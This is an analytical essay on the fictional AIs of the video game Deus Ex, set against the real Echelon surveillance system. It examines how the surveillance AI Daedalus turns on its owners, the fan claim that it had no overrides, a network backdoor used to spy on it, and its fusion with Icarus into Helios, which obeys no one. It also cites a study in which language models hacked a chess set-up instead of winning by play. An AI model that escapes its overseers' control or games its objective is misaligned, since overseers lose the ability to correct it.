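# The AIs of Deus Ex: Daedalus, Icarus and Helios

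## The game, its makers and its factions

The American studio Ion Storm developed the video game *Deus Ex*, and the British publisher Eidos Interactive released it in June 2000. It is set in the 2050s, in a world of plague, terrorism and economic collapse, and follows a government agent who discovers that his superiors belong to a conspiracy to rule the world. Three artificial intelligences shape the later part of the story. Daedalus, a surveillance system, turns against its owners, who send its replacement, Icarus, to destroy it. The two fuse into Helios, which asks the player to merge with it and govern humanity. The title shortens *deus ex machina*, Latin for "a god from a machine", the theatrical term for a figure who arrives without warning and resolves the plot. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Deus Ex* entry reads the title almost literally, because the game is about making gods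 out of people and machines, and the player decides whether such a god should exist.

The player sees the world through the eyes of the agent, JC Denton, and can shoot, sneak, hack or talk through most situations, improving JC's skills and implants along the way. In *Postmortem*, his account of the production, Warren Spector recalls "choice" and "consequence" as the words his team used most. He also admits to "plenty of illusion" in the player's freedom, since the plot follows a fixed line whatever the player does. The exception is the ending, which the designers kept independent of everything before it so that the player reaches the last level free to choose any of three futures for the world.

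### Who made it

Spector directed and produced the game. He had been trying to make something like it since the early 1990s, at first as *Troubleshooter*, a plain action game about an ex-policeman and hostage-takers. In 1997 John Romero, co-founder of Ion Storm, offered him money and creative freedom, and Spector built a team of about twenty in Austin, Texas. They spent six months on planning and twenty-eight in full production. Harvey Smith, the lead designer, cut a sprawling story down to its final form. Sheldon Pacotti, who went to his job interview thinking the studio wanted a programmer, became lead writer and wrote most of the script. Robin Todd, credited as Chris Todd, wrote in-game documents and the opening and closing scenes. Austin Grossman wrote short incidental lines and reworked conversations.

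Several of these people shaped the game's politics. In the interviews that make up Rock Paper Shotgun's *Deus Ex at 20* (2020), Grossman traces most of the political thinking to conversations between Spector and Pacotti. Pacotti calls himself a very political writer, says any allusions to Michel Foucault (the French philosopher of surveillance and power) are probably his, and remembers raiding Spector's shelves for books about the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service. Todd recalls that nobody began with a thesis. Pacotti cared about conspiracy and socialism, Todd liked cyberpunk fiction, and Austin was a political town. These varied influences help explain why the game's characters argue about power so often and from such different positions.

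Critics liked the game. The PC version averages 90 out of 100 on the review aggregator Metacritic, although reviewers faulted the voice acting and disagreed about the graphics. American players bought 138,840 copies, worth about $5 million, by the end of 2000, and worldwide sales had passed one million by April 2009. Todd remembers several reviewers remarking that a player who crept around could overhear guards discussing communist philosophy, which people did not expect from a shooter at the time.

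### The plot up to JC's defection

A lethal disease, the Gray Death, has spread across the world. It has no cure, and its vaccine, Ambrosia, goes to the rich and powerful. The United Nations Anti-Terrorist Coalition (UNATCO) fights the armed groups that raid Ambrosia shipments. Its headquarters are on Liberty Island in New York, next to the Statue of Liberty, which a bomb has wrecked.

The player learns what lies behind this arrangement before JC does. *Deus Ex*, a fan's annotated edition of the game's writing, reproduces Todd's script for the opening scene, in which the industrialist Bob Page talks with Walton Simons beneath a sculpture of a hand grasping the Earth. An infected senator is about to install Simons at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in exchange for a place on the vaccine list. Simons worries that the riots may get out of hand, but Page would rather let the bodies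 pile up because he expects the public to beg the two of them for rescue in the end. Simons says he has someone inside UNATCO. Page boasts that their "electronic sentience" is far ahead of their rivals', which is the first hint of the AIs to come. He finishes by looking forward to a new order in which he and Simons will be not just kings but gods.

JC knows none of this when he starts work. He and his brother Paul are the only UNATCO agents with nanotechnological implants. He first fights the National Secessionist Forces (NSF), American rebels who have stolen a shipment of Ambrosia. While following the trail, he finds that Paul has joined them after learning that the Gray Death is man-made and that its owners use it to gain power. Simons triggers a kill switch in Paul's body that leaves him twenty-four hours to live. JC's superior, Joseph Manderley, then orders JC to Hong Kong to kill a hacker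 named Tracer Tong. JC instead goes to Paul's hideout in New York, learns more about the people UNATCO serves, and becomes a target himself, with his own kill switch running. He wakes in a secret prison that turns out to be under UNATCO headquarters. A stranger called Daedalus, who JC assumes is a human hacker, helps him escape.

The prison belongs to Majestic 12, a conspiracy led by Page, whose company VersaLife manufactures the virus. The name comes from UFO lore, where it refers to a committee that the American government supposedly set up to investigate flying saucers. The conspiracy broke away from the Illuminati, a much older society that had secretly steered the world and that Page dismisses as pretentious old men. Morgan Everett leads what is left of the Illuminati from Paris and wants to regain their former position. He says the Gray Death began as an aid to human augmentation, before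 Page and Simons stole it and turned it into a weapon. Tong, in Hong Kong, disables JC's kill switch and becomes his ally. He opposes rule by any hidden elite and comes to favour bringing down the global communications network on which such rule depends. X-51 is a group of scientists who have deserted Majestic 12 and taken refuge at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. Everett, Tong and Helios each urge the player to choose a different ending.

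### A world in which the conspiracy theories are true

Grossman remembers the project's guiding note as "All conspiracy theories are true." Spector's shorthand was James Bond meets *The X-Files*, the 1990s television series about two FBI agents and a government cover-up of alien contact, and he set the story in the real world as it would be if conspiracy enthusiasts were right. Everything in the game had to be real, based on something real, or at least based on something somebody believed. The team read about the Kennedy assassination, Area 51 (the secret American air base in Nevada), and the tunnels that Freemasons had supposedly dug under Denver's airport. Most of this research never reached the game. Playthroughline's *Script* (2016), a commentary on a later game in the series, lists what did, including the Illuminati, Majestic 12, Area 51, FEMA, grey aliens, black helicopters and Echelon,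 and credits the writers with fitting it all into a straight-faced story.

Daedalus descends from Echelon, one of the items on that list. In the game's world, a surveillance AI is therefore like a black helicopter, a 1990s rumour that turns out to be accurate. That is a good reason to be careful about reading Daedalus as a forecast of computing.

Spector's postmortem includes his first proposal for the game, from 1997, which names five models. The world was to resemble those of *The X-Files* and *Men in Black*. The plot was to combine *The Manchurian Candidate*, about a brainwashed assassin, *RoboCop*, about a policeman whom a corporation rebuilds as a machine, and *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970 film about a defence computer that takes command of the people who built it. The story he outlined, about augmented agents with brainwashing devices in their heads, clearly reflects the first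 two of these films, but it contains no thinking machine like the one in *Colossus*. Its villain is a man known only as Adam, the most ambitious member of a secret cabal, who plans to end the chaos of the 2050s by making mankind choose between death and obedience in an orderly world without suffering. In the finished game, several parties, including a machine, share this ambition to put the world in order.

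Much else changed between the proposal and the release. The design document grew from 300 pages in March 1998 to more than 500 a year later, with missions in Siberia and on the Moon, before the team cut it to 270. Spector's planners invented more than 200 characters. Pacotti inherited a story bible with pages for about 100 and estimates that perhaps half of those reached the game. PC Gamer's *Early Deus Ex concepts involved "elements of conspiracy theory with X-Files weirdness"* describes a planned plot in which Majestic 12 acted far more openly, Mexico invaded Texas, and Tong was a mercenary.

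### The real Echelon

Echelon was also a real surveillance system, and it was in the news while Ion Storm was finishing the game. *The ECHELON Affair* (Piodi and Mombelli, 2014), a history written for the European Parliament's research service, defines it as a system for intercepting telephone calls, faxes and e-mail that the United States ran with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand under a secret agreement known as UKUSA. The NSA was the main American agency behind it. The first semi-official description came in 1998, in two pages of a study for the Parliament's technology-assessment panel. According to that study, Echelon, unlike most Cold War spying systems, chiefly targeted non-military communications, intercepting very large quantities of messages indiscriminately and then picking out the valuable ones with "artificial intelligence aids". A second study followed in 1999. On 30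 March 2000, twelve weeks before the game went on sale, the Parliament held a debate formally on the existence of "an artificial intelligence system" that let the United States monitor all telephone and electronic communications in the European Union.

The system was less capable than that wording suggests. According to Piodi and Mombelli, the selection consisted basically of automated checks against control lists, meaning the names of people and organisations associated with a message. Contrary to press reports, computers at the end of the 1990s could not pick out a given word in a telephone conversation, although they could search for conversations on a given subject. A temporary committee of the European Parliament spent a year on the matter and reported in 2001. According to the summary in the Parliament's *Echelon interception system* file, the committee had no formal proof but considered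 the network's existence "no longer in doubt", and judged its capabilities much less extensive than parts of the media had assumed. The Parliament adopted the resulting resolution on 5 September 2001, by 367 votes to 154 with 34 abstentions.

The public record around 2000 included a real interception network, official papers that used the words "artificial intelligence" to describe it, and many exaggerated claims about what it could do. The game's writers started from the exaggerated version. In an essay that players can find early on, the UNATCO agent Anna Navarre calls for cameras at every intersection, computer analysis of every phone call, e-mail and letter, and a fully electronic economy in which machines search each transaction for suspicious activity. She adds that UNATCO is close to achieving this, and that people under such surveillance will be free because they will be safe. The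 annotator of the texts takes her essay as one of the first signs that Echelon is at work in the story. The real system compared messages with lists that people had written, whereas the fiction adds a machine that can understand what it intercepts and decide for itself who counts as a terrorist.

### Which evidence counts

The sources disagree about what Daedalus and Helios are and why they act as they do. The largest source is the spoken dialogue of the finished game, which fills a file of more than a megabyte. The written texts inside the game (e-mails, newspapers, handbooks, notes) come to about a third of that. Outside the game, there is an official strategy guide, a licensed companion for players, and the *Deus Ex Bible*, the developers' background document. Playthroughline's *Script* (2011) describes the Bible as a tool for keeping the game world consistent during development, with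 an account of the world of 2052 and the history that led up to it.

The date of the story is disputed. One UNATCO text says a law of 2042 was passed ten years earlier, which sets the story in 2052, the year the developers originally had in mind. The annotator concludes from other references in the game that the action cannot begin before 20 November 2055. He considers the mismatch a simple inconsistency left over from an early stage of writing.

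The discrepancies matter more for the AIs. The Deus Ex Wiki, a fan-run encyclopedia, separates out an origin story for Daedalus, in which Morgan Everett conceived the AI, because that material appears in the Bible but the developers cut it entirely from the game. The Bible's editors treated it as binding "whenever possible but not necessarily with religious fervor". Some of its content comes from earlier design documents. Spector gave a number of those to an archive at the University of Texas at Austin, but most of that collection remains unreleased, according to the Deus Ex Wiki, so it is often hard to tell when or why the team dropped an idea.

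Dialogue in the finished game should take precedence, because the makers chose to release it after all their cuts and because it contains the AIs' own words. The in-game texts come next. The strategy guide is useful as commentary on points the game doesn't cover, and the Bible shows what the developers once intended but may later have abandoned.

The rule settles what the characters say, but some of them lie. Manderley's essays on terrorism present the NSF as common criminals and UNATCO as the protector of the public, and a player who has seen the opening scene already has reason to doubt him. The same caution applies to what Everett and Page say about the machines they hope to control, and to what the machines say about themselves.

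## How Daedalus came to treat its owners as terrorists

### The content-recognition problem

An agency that intercepts every message in the world collects far more text than its staff can read, and Daedalus began as an attempt to find the few messages that matter. JC hears about this from Alex Jacobson, a UNATCO computer specialist who later goes over to Tong. JC asks him about the name because Daedalus keeps speaking to JC through his infolink, the transceiver in his head. In the Deus Ex Wiki's transcript, Jacobson says he has read on anonymous cryptography boards that Daedalus was a government AI project, Echelon IV, meant to "beat the old content-recognition problem" by searching terabytes of intercepted messages for subversive content. According to the same boards, the problem was too hard, and the government scrapped the project after spending a lot of public money on it.

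The real Echelon checked messages against lists, which are a poor way to find subversive messages because people who are plotting something avoid the obvious words, and journalists and novelists use them often. To do better than a list, a machine has to work out what a message means and then decide whether that meaning is subversive. That decision is a political judgement, so somebody has to supply the standard for it.

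The wiki traces the technical solution to Morpheus, the prototype in Everett's house. Everett wrote a language of heuristics (rules of thumb that give usable answers without checking every possibility) for Morpheus, which could express the highest and most compact tier of any pyramid of knowledge. In a surveillance system, the intercepted messages would form the base of such a pyramid, and a conclusion like "this group is planning an attack" would sit at the top. The wiki cites no dialogue for the step from Morpheus to Daedalus, but it fits Everett's statement that he designed Daedalus and that it replaced Echelon III.

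### Code on every device

Everett also tells JC that earlier surveillance was "daemon-based". A daemon is a program that runs in the background and waits for a task. He says Daedalus is more distributed, with a "blip" of its code running on every communication device on the planet.

The traffic also passes through Area 51. Sam Carter, who runs UNATCO's armoury, tells JC that the NSA has had the Internet hardwired through there since the 2030s. Gary Savage, the leader of X-51, says nobody can use Internet 3, the network of the period, without a machine at Area 51 detecting it.

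Players can see this arrangement on the game's computers, where, according to the Deus Ex Wiki, the network address at the bottom of the screen begins with Daedalus's name, followed by the owner of the local network. These local networks include those of the US Navy, a Hong Kong convenience shop, the NSF, X-51, Page Industries, an Illuminati information system and Majestic 12. Daedalus therefore carries its own owners' correspondence along with everyone else's.

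That correspondence is incriminating, and surveillance of the public alone would have missed it. In an e-mail that players can find in a Majestic 12 laboratory in New York, Simons approves a plan to put the Gray Death into the city's water through its treatment plants, and compliments the planner on his casualty figures. Later, in Hong Kong, players can read his instructions for spreading the virus by air over New York, Washington and other cities. He wants future shipments of the weaponised particles to be at least 92 per cent effective, and 95 per cent within eight weeks. *Deus Ex*, the annotated edition of the game's texts, includes both messages and a note in which Paul says he has documents on UNATCO's part in bombing the Statue of Liberty.

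### The classification

When JC meets Everett in Paris, he asks whether Daedalus was a Majestic 12 tool that rebelled. Everett calls it "more of a pattern-matching error" and says Daedalus classified Majestic 12 as a terrorist group, alongside the NSF and Silhouette. The Deus Ex Wiki describes Silhouette as a loosely organised band of intellectuals and pranksters based in France.

Everett doesn't say where Daedalus got its idea of a terrorist group. The wiki's editors infer that it learned from the groups its owners had already designated, and that this corrupted its definition because the owners called people terrorists simply for resisting them. No dialogue they cite supports the inference directly, but UNATCO's files make it plausible. UNATCO counts more than 1,250 active terrorist organisations. Its entry on Silhouette first describes spoof television commercials, in which a child is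 told to eat memory chips for breakfast, and then links the group to murders. In its entry on the Templars, a European secret society, UNATCO concedes that some people doubt they are terrorists, since they use blackmail and financial fraud instead of guns and bombs. X-51 is listed for illegal research and for a disaster that flooded southern California, which UNATCO attributes to it on the basis of "computer profiling".

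Manderley comes closer to defining terrorism in an essay on threat profiling. He dismisses attacks on symbols as what the weak resort to and argues that true terrorism escalates towards acts of war, with nuclear, biological or chemical weapons as the classic means. He also includes rogue software, and encryption that lets terrorists coordinate smuggling. In another essay he praises the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the American military used in Vietnam to rank villages from 1 to 5 for safety. He says UNATCO's field reports borrow from it, so UNATCO already turns political loyalty into scores.

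Majestic 12 matches these files better than most of the groups in them, because it spread a plague, bombed a monument, blackmailed politicians and kept its command hidden.

### How Daedalus fights

Daedalus has few weapons of its own. Jacobson later helps Everett modify it and finds that its kernel, the core of the program, does almost nothing except collect data. He has to add the ability to wipe memory and stop other programs' processes. Before that, Daedalus can mostly just read, send messages and manipulate permissions, so it relies on people to do what it can't.

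In *Deus Ex*, Daedalus helps JC by e-mail. It writes to Jock, a pilot in Hong Kong and a friend of Paul's, telling him to return to New York if he has any loyalty to his friends. It admits that it can't tell whether Paul is alive, but it has secured authorisation for Jock to fly a stealth helicopter out of a Majestic 12 base. Jock then flies JC out of New York. In a second e-mail, sent to JC's computer at UNATCO headquarters, Daedalus warns him that his pursuers are closing in and tells him to leave the building.

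There is human help inside the building too. A message from Silhouette's "Minister of True Lies" thanks Carter for helping to compromise UNATCO's security. The writer doesn't know who Daedalus is but expects JC to be an asset to the cause of freedom. Majestic 12's officers blame their scrambled security grid on a failed break-in by a Silhouette cell, and none of them mentions suspecting the surveillance system.

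The Cutting Room Floor's *Deus Ex/Conversation Comments*, a collection of the developers' notes on the dialogue, records another step. If Paul has died by the time of the escape, Daedalus reports that it has sent Tong an image of Paul's datavault, the data store in his body. Majestic 12's surgeons had been trying to salvage the same data. Daedalus then gives JC the code for the exit.

Once JC reaches Hong Kong, Daedalus explains itself more fully in a third e-mail. It identifies UNATCO as an arm of Majestic 12, which uses "force and intimidation" to seize absolute control and has engineered the Gray Death. It tells JC to find and destroy the Universal Constructor, the machine beneath VersaLife's building that makes the virus. JC's brother has been helping, Daedalus writes, but no longer can, so JC must take his place.

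According to the wiki, Daedalus locked UNATCO out and left it "blind". But Carter, whom the wiki cites, tells JC only that UNATCO knew the system had become unreliable and that nobody knew why. He doesn't describe a blackout, though an unreliable surveillance system might be worse for its users than a dead one, since they may go on trusting it.

The e-mails also complicate Everett's explanation. If Daedalus is fighting everyone it has classed as a terrorist, it should be fighting Silhouette. Instead it accepts Silhouette's help, and it recruits two brothers whom UNATCO has declared enemies. The classification may explain why Daedalus attacks Majestic 12, but it can't by itself explain how Daedalus chooses its allies. Perhaps it ranks threats and uses the smaller ones against the greater, though this is never stated in the game.

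### Three origin stories

Everett's account is one of three. The second comes from the Deus Ex Bible, as summarised by the Deus Ex Wiki. In this version, Everett conceived Daedalus to advise the powerful by estimating the likelihood of anything from storms and asteroid collisions to war. Page took over the design for a narrower purpose. Majestic 12 controlled the communications media, but the number of new outlets and the unregulated Internet 3 threatened to overwhelm it. Page therefore built a computer under Mount Weather, a government facility in Virginia, to evaluate content and recommend ways to control it in real time.

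Daedalus became self-aware by accident. Page didn't know he had made a machine that could learn and modify itself faster than people could follow. While reading through Majestic 12's network, Daedalus noticed that human hardship was growing although secret societies were supposedly in charge of the world. It also found that the Gray Death was man-made, and its search for the source of the virus and a cure set it against its owners. It allied with Paul, and through his infolink it could advise him and at times see through his eyes. Paul occasionally had flashes of its presence in his mind. The developers planned a mission at Mount Weather in which Daedalus would supply information about the cure, but they cut the location.

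Prima's official strategy guide, quoted on the wiki, gives a third account. In it, Daedalus believes that information should be free and passes for a respected outlaw hacker who retaliates against attempts to restrict access to data. It is actually the first successful autonomous AI. A mysterious organisation built it so well that it "managed to convince them that they'd failed" and then escaped.

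These accounts can't all be true. They disagree about whether the makers knew what they had. In the guide, Daedalus fools them, but in *Deus Ex* a Majestic 12 security officer mentions as a routine matter that amateurs are trying to hack "the main Daedalus system", and he changes the door codes as a precaution. He would have little reason to do that if he believed the project had failed. Jacobson's rumour of a scrapped programme makes more sense as a cover story, which is how the wiki's editors take it, and the guide's version looks like an embellishment of that rumour. Daedalus also had no need to escape if, as in Everett's account, he designed it to run on every device.

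The conflict over motive is harder to settle. Spoken dialogue is stronger evidence than the Bible, so Everett's account of a classification error is better supported. But Everett designed Daedalus and hopes to use it, which gives him a reason to blame a fault in its matching rather than its purpose. None of Daedalus's three e-mails mentions terrorism. The one to Hong Kong is about a man-made plague and the conspiracy behind it, which is much closer to the Bible's account. It even keeps Paul as an earlier helper, a detail that the wiki's editors list among those the developers cut entirely.

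The two accounts could be combined. Daedalus might have matched Majestic 12 to a pattern first and worked out the rest of its case afterwards, or the evidence about the plague might have led to the match. Either reading fits the finished game, but Daedalus's accidental self-awareness appears only in the Bible.

### The claim about overrides

The Deus Ex Wiki attributes the revolt to the corrupted definition and Majestic 12's own use of terror. It gives a third cause, that Daedalus "did not have any overrides", so its programmed directives took precedence over any command. If this were established, the revolt would be a failure of control as well as of classification.

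The wiki cites no source for this claim, and none of the dialogue it quotes mentions overrides. The dialogue does show that Page responded by deploying Icarus, which Carter calls the same system with a few modifications. Page may have done this because he couldn't command Daedalus. He may also have been able to command it but stopped trusting it, or had no practical way of removing it because its code was running on every phone in the world.

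Majestic 12's habits are slight evidence against the claim. Its engineers put remote controls into nearly everything. Nano-augmented agents have kill switches, mechanically augmented agents die when they hear certain phrases, and the stealth helicopter can be disabled in flight. It would be strange to leave such a device out of a surveillance AI. The writers may have intended the omission as an irony, but they don't seem to have written it down. The claim is best treated as a fan's inference about why Page needed Icarus.

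### Was it an error?

For comparison, a newspaper report in *Deus Ex* describes a real pattern-matching error. Three people are walking home from a Paris café under martial law when a military robot, which carries a visual database of thousands of wanted criminals, mistakes them for terrorists and shoots them dead. A soldier runs to the control station but fails to shut the robot down, and it keeps trying to fire after it runs out of ammunition. The police prefect defends the programme the same day.

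That robot was wrong about the facts, since its victims weren't the people in its database, but Daedalus is right that Majestic 12 spreads a biological weapon and rules by fear. If terrorism means what Manderley's essay takes it to mean, Daedalus classified its owners correctly, and Everett can call this an error only in the sense that they didn't want it. TV Tropes, a fan wiki of storytelling conventions, gives the popular version, that Daedalus was programmed to hunt terrorist groups and its creators qualified, but oddly lists it under a heading for AIs that go wrong.

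A defender of Everett could reasonably reply that most definitions of terrorism exclude lawful force. Police officers and soldiers carry weapons, keep secrets and frighten people, and a classifier that flagged them all would be useless. On this view, a well-designed system would not have flagged Majestic 12, because it works through UNATCO and FEMA, which are legal bodies.

An exemption for lawful force wouldn't cover Majestic 12. No legislature created it, no public body can hold it accountable, and releasing a plague into a city's water supply isn't lawful police work. To be safe from Daedalus, the group would need an exemption by name, but a rule in a global surveillance system to ignore Majestic 12 would also be a record that Majestic 12 exists. The reason for the missing exemption isn't given in the game, but Majestic 12 hides from most of its own employees and might well have hesitated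 to write one.

### An invented example

A small calculation shows what such an exemption does and doesn't change. The scores below are invented for this example. Each group scores from 0 to 3 on each of four features. The owners have labelled two groups as terrorist and two as harmless, and the program has to learn to tell the two kinds apart.

| Group | Owners' label | Violence | Mass-casualty weapons | Hidden communications | Coercion of officials | Total |
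|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | terrorist | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Silhouette | terrorist | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| City police | harmless | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Hospital charity | harmless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Illuminati | none | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Majestic 12 | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |

The lowest total among the labelled terrorists is 5, and the highest among the harmless groups is 3. The program sets its threshold halfway between them, at 4, and flags every group that reaches it. This sorts all four labelled groups correctly. The program also flags both unlabelled groups, Majestic 12 by a very wide margin.

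If the owners added a rule that removed Majestic 12 from the results, the program would still measure the same things and give the group a total of 12, but it wouldn't report it. The Illuminati would stay on the list because no such rule protects them.

To avoid naming themselves, the owners could label Majestic 12 harmless and let the program learn the threshold again. This wouldn't work with simple totals, because a threshold high enough to exempt a score of 12 would also exempt the NSF and Silhouette, and the system would catch nobody. A more flexible program could give the features different weights. If it subtracted three points for each point under mass-casualty weapons instead of adding one, Majestic 12 would fall to 0 while the NSF and Silhouette kept their scores of 6 and 5. The program would then sort every labelled group as its owners wished, but it would also treat possession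 of a plague as evidence that a group is harmless.

AI researchers call this kind of fault a misspecified objective, meaning that the system pursues the goal its designers wrote down, which differs from what they want. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) told language models to win against a chess engine and found that some often hacked the game's set-up instead of playing better chess. On Everett's account, Daedalus reaches its result without any such hack, by applying its criterion as written to people its authors had tacitly exempted.

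### Everett's ally

When Everett says that Daedalus put Majestic 12 on the same list as the NSF and Silhouette, JC suggests that the Illuminati must be on it too and wonders whether Daedalus is really on Everett's side. In the Deus Ex Wiki's transcript of the exchange, Everett doesn't deny it. He replies that what matters is that Daedalus opposes Majestic 12, and that they must help it destroy the group's intelligence apparatus.

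Everett's alliance with Daedalus therefore rests only on a shared enemy. Everett wants to restore the secret rule of the Illuminati. He asks JC to connect Daedalus to the American military networks and, with Jacobson's help, give it the power to destroy other systems. If Daedalus won, it would have those powers and would still use the same criterion to identify terrorists, with one enemy removed from its list.

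## Icarus and the fusion that produced Helios

By the time JC reaches Paris, Majestic 12 has put a second AI, Icarus, on the network, and Daedalus is losing to it. Everett says he must get Daedalus onto the military networks before Icarus destroys it completely.

### A modified copy

Icarus is Daedalus with the few modifications that Carter mentions to JC. In the Deus Ex Wiki's transcript of their conversation, JC describes Daedalus and Icarus as two Echelon AIs. Both sides of the conflict therefore have an AI of Everett's design. This dialogue contradicts the short plot summaries, which often make Icarus a separate surveillance AI that Daedalus happens to fuse with.

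Carter doesn't list the modifications, and the remark doesn't mention stability or ease of control. The wiki still cites it as the source for the claim that Icarus was supposedly more stable and easier to control. Page would certainly have wanted both qualities after Daedalus turned on him.

The names Daedalus and Icarus suit an AI and its copy. In Greek myth, Daedalus is the craftsman who makes wings for himself and his son Icarus, who flies too near the sun and falls into the sea. Helios is the sun. The *Deus Ex Bible* confirms that the developers had the mythical Daedalus in mind, although it misspells the name as "Daedelus" 28 times and spells it correctly 24 times.

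### How Icarus displaced Daedalus

Daedalus was spread over so many devices that Icarus had to work its way through the network to push it out. According to the wiki, this began around the time JC was in New York, on his way to sink a freighter carrying the Gray Death.

The evidence is a garbled message in which Daedalus tells JC, "Incorrect inform -- ps -al || attach. Streets clear. No danger." On Unix systems, "ps -al" lists running programs, and to "attach" to a program usually means taking control of it while it runs. A program might use these two steps to find and take over another. The Cutting Room Floor preserves a developer's note that suggests, with a question mark, that the command might be static and "attach" might be Icarus speaking faintly for the first time. The site's editors point out that Icarus can't be heard in the finished recording and first speaks in Paris.

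The wiki cites this message as evidence that Icarus came online at this point and that UNATCO, and through it Majestic 12, recovered its global surveillance. The message is weak evidence for this. It does suggest that JC can no longer rely on what Daedalus tells him because, according to the wiki, UNATCO is about to launch a dragnet for him when Daedalus says the streets are clear.

Daedalus recruited JC through e-mail and his infolink. In Paris, Icarus, a modified copy of Daedalus, uses the same kind of access to threaten him. One text in *Deus Ex*, the annotated edition, repeats "ICARUS FOUND YOU!!!" line after line, then advises running. Icarus also calls JC and says that a new age is coming but he won't live to see it. Icarus is repeating a phrase of its owner, Page, who promised Simons "a new age" in the opening scene.

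### Why Daedalus needed new functions

Daedalus was built to collect data and is poorly equipped to defend itself. Jacobson, whom Tong sends to help Everett, says it lacks "memory wipes, thread termination, that kind of thing".

Both additions address the same problem. If the two AIs are running on the same telephone exchange, Daedalus can read what Icarus is doing there, but nothing in its original design lets it stop Icarus. Thread termination would give it that ability, where a thread is a single sequence of instructions that a computer is carrying out. But a program can start again from whatever remains in memory, so Daedalus must be able to erase that too. The wiki calls the result a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to the next.

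Icarus presumably already had functions of this kind, since it could hardly have been destroying Daedalus without them. They may have been among the few modifications Carter mentions.

Daedalus also needs a route to Icarus. Everett says the X-51 scientists at Vandenberg have "the kind of connection Daedalus will need", but he doesn't explain why it needs the American military network, which JC calls Milnet. The most likely explanation is that Majestic 12 monitors the world's traffic from Area 51, a military base, so an attack on the centre of Icarus, and not just its scattered code, has to come through military lines.

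Gary Savage, who is to provide the connection, barely knows what it is for. When JC asks for it, Savage remembers only that Everett said something about an artificial intelligence, the Echelon system, and Icarus and Daedalus. JC promises to explain later. Savage's group is trying to finish a Universal Constructor that could make a cure for the Gray Death, and Majestic 12's soldiers are attacking the base to stop them. JC helps the scientists fight off the soldiers, and according to the wiki, Daedalus reaches the military network through the infolink in JC's head.

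### The Aquinas Protocol

Page was waiting for this attack and could follow its preparation. According to a news report in *Deus Ex*, he unveiled Aquinas at a press conference in Washington. It replaced the patchwork of protocols (the rules by which computers exchange data) that the Net had used. Page Industries had reportedly spent almost five years and more than a billion credits on it. Page thanked the NSA for its trust and announced that Aquinas would carry nearly all of the world's network traffic from noon that day. It would greatly expand capacity without new hardware, so people had little reason to refuse it.

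In an e-mail to a colleague, an engineer named Jim Macdonald says that while examining the latest compression protocols, he noticed a quirk in the encryption that works "just like a backdoor". An eavesdropper could combine offsets from several successive packets, the small blocks in which a network carries data, to generate what Macdonald calls a time differential key. With that key, the eavesdropper could read everything that Aquinas carries and rewrite whole messages in transit. Macdonald thinks the quirk is a mistake and wonders whether to report it to earn some credit with Page.

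Page almost certainly knew. After the fusion he gloats: "You forgot about the Aquinas Protocol. I was listening to Daedalus all along, waiting..."

This weakness would hurt Daedalus more than most users of the network. Daedalus's code is spread over countless devices, and the pieces can act together only by exchanging messages. If Aquinas carried those messages, Page could read Daedalus's plans while it was still forming them, and perhaps tamper with them. The game's characters don't discuss this, but it would explain how he could listen to Daedalus as well as the people it wrote to.

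Everett should have remembered Aquinas. In a message that players can find in Paris, he tells Beth DuClare, his partner in the Illuminati, that the protocols are "crude, but effective" and that they must stop writing to each other over the Net. He will give her a chip holding twenty single-use codes, each standing for a time and place they have already agreed on. Either of them can then call a meeting by sending any message in the right code, and an eavesdropper who read it would not learn where to go. DuClare died in September, apparently before Page's press conference, so either Majestic 12 was using Aquinas before it told the public or the game's writers confused the order of events.

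Although Everett took great care over his appointments, he then sent Daedalus into battle across a network his enemy could read. He may have believed the military lines were safe. Savage, who used to work at Area 51, thinks the plan was hopeless because of what the machines there can detect. "I don't know what Everett was expecting to accomplish," he says.

### What each side expected and what it got

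The merger is brief. Daedalus begins a line with the words "I am". The Cutting Room Floor records a developer's note that the next two lines should dissolve into blasts of static as the AIs merge, but the finished game has no static. The two AIs become a single entity called Helios.

Deus Ex never explains in any detail why Daedalus and Icarus merged when their owners had sent them to destroy each other. Their shared origin is a plausible reason. Programmers often merge two versions of a program that have diverged, but merging two programs with nothing in common would be very difficult. Because both descend from the Echelon kernel, they might well store information in compatible forms, and an attempt by either to take over the other could end with both running as one. If Icarus were unrelated to Daedalus, as popular summaries describe it, the fusion would be much harder to explain.

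Everett had expected Daedalus to win and wreck Majestic 12's intelligence system. Instead, he lost the only AI fighting on his side. When JC tells Carter what happened, Carter concludes that Everett had tried to gain power and that the plan backfired.

Page's expectations are less clear. The wiki states that he intended the merger, drawing on an e-mail to Simons that players can read only when they reach Area 51, after the merger. Simons has worked out that JC is cooperating with both Everett and Daedalus. Page orders an attack on Vandenberg but tells Simons not to worry about Daedalus, because he has made improvements to Icarus that "might surprise even Everett". So Page had prepared a trap, but he doesn't mention a merger in this e-mail or in his boast about listening. He could have written both if he expected Icarus to absorb Daedalus rather than merge with it.

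A technical report from Area 51 is better evidence for the wiki's view. According to the report, engineers have finally fixed the last faults in the equipment Page plans to use to join his mind to Helios. They must have started work on it before Helios existed, so Page either foresaw the merger that produced Helios or had ordered an interface for Icarus that his staff then adapted.

Whatever he had planned, Page believes, with some reason, that he has won. Daedalus no longer fights him, the world's traffic still runs through Area 51, and Helios keeps its archives there. Julia, a staff member, breaks into the archives and finds files and messages going back almost a hundred years. When JC tells Carter that Page seems to think he has won, Carter says "Perhaps", but he would bet that Page's control is "less than absolute" if parts of Daedalus are still active inside the new system. Page had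 also owned the machines that ran Daedalus, and that hadn't made Daedalus loyal. Carter is right to doubt Page's control, because Helios obeys neither Page nor Everett and eventually asks JC to join it.

Everett might have anticipated this. In a notebook in *Deus Ex*, he puzzles over the changing moods of Morpheus, an earlier prototype that he kept isolated in his house. He writes that tiny disturbances become impossible to quantify in sufficiently sophisticated systems, and that Morpheus could predict its own behaviour only with the help of a system orders of magnitude more complex. Although he couldn't explain Morpheus's moods, his plan depended on what two far larger AIs would do when they met.

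### Adam, Ada and a space station called Helios

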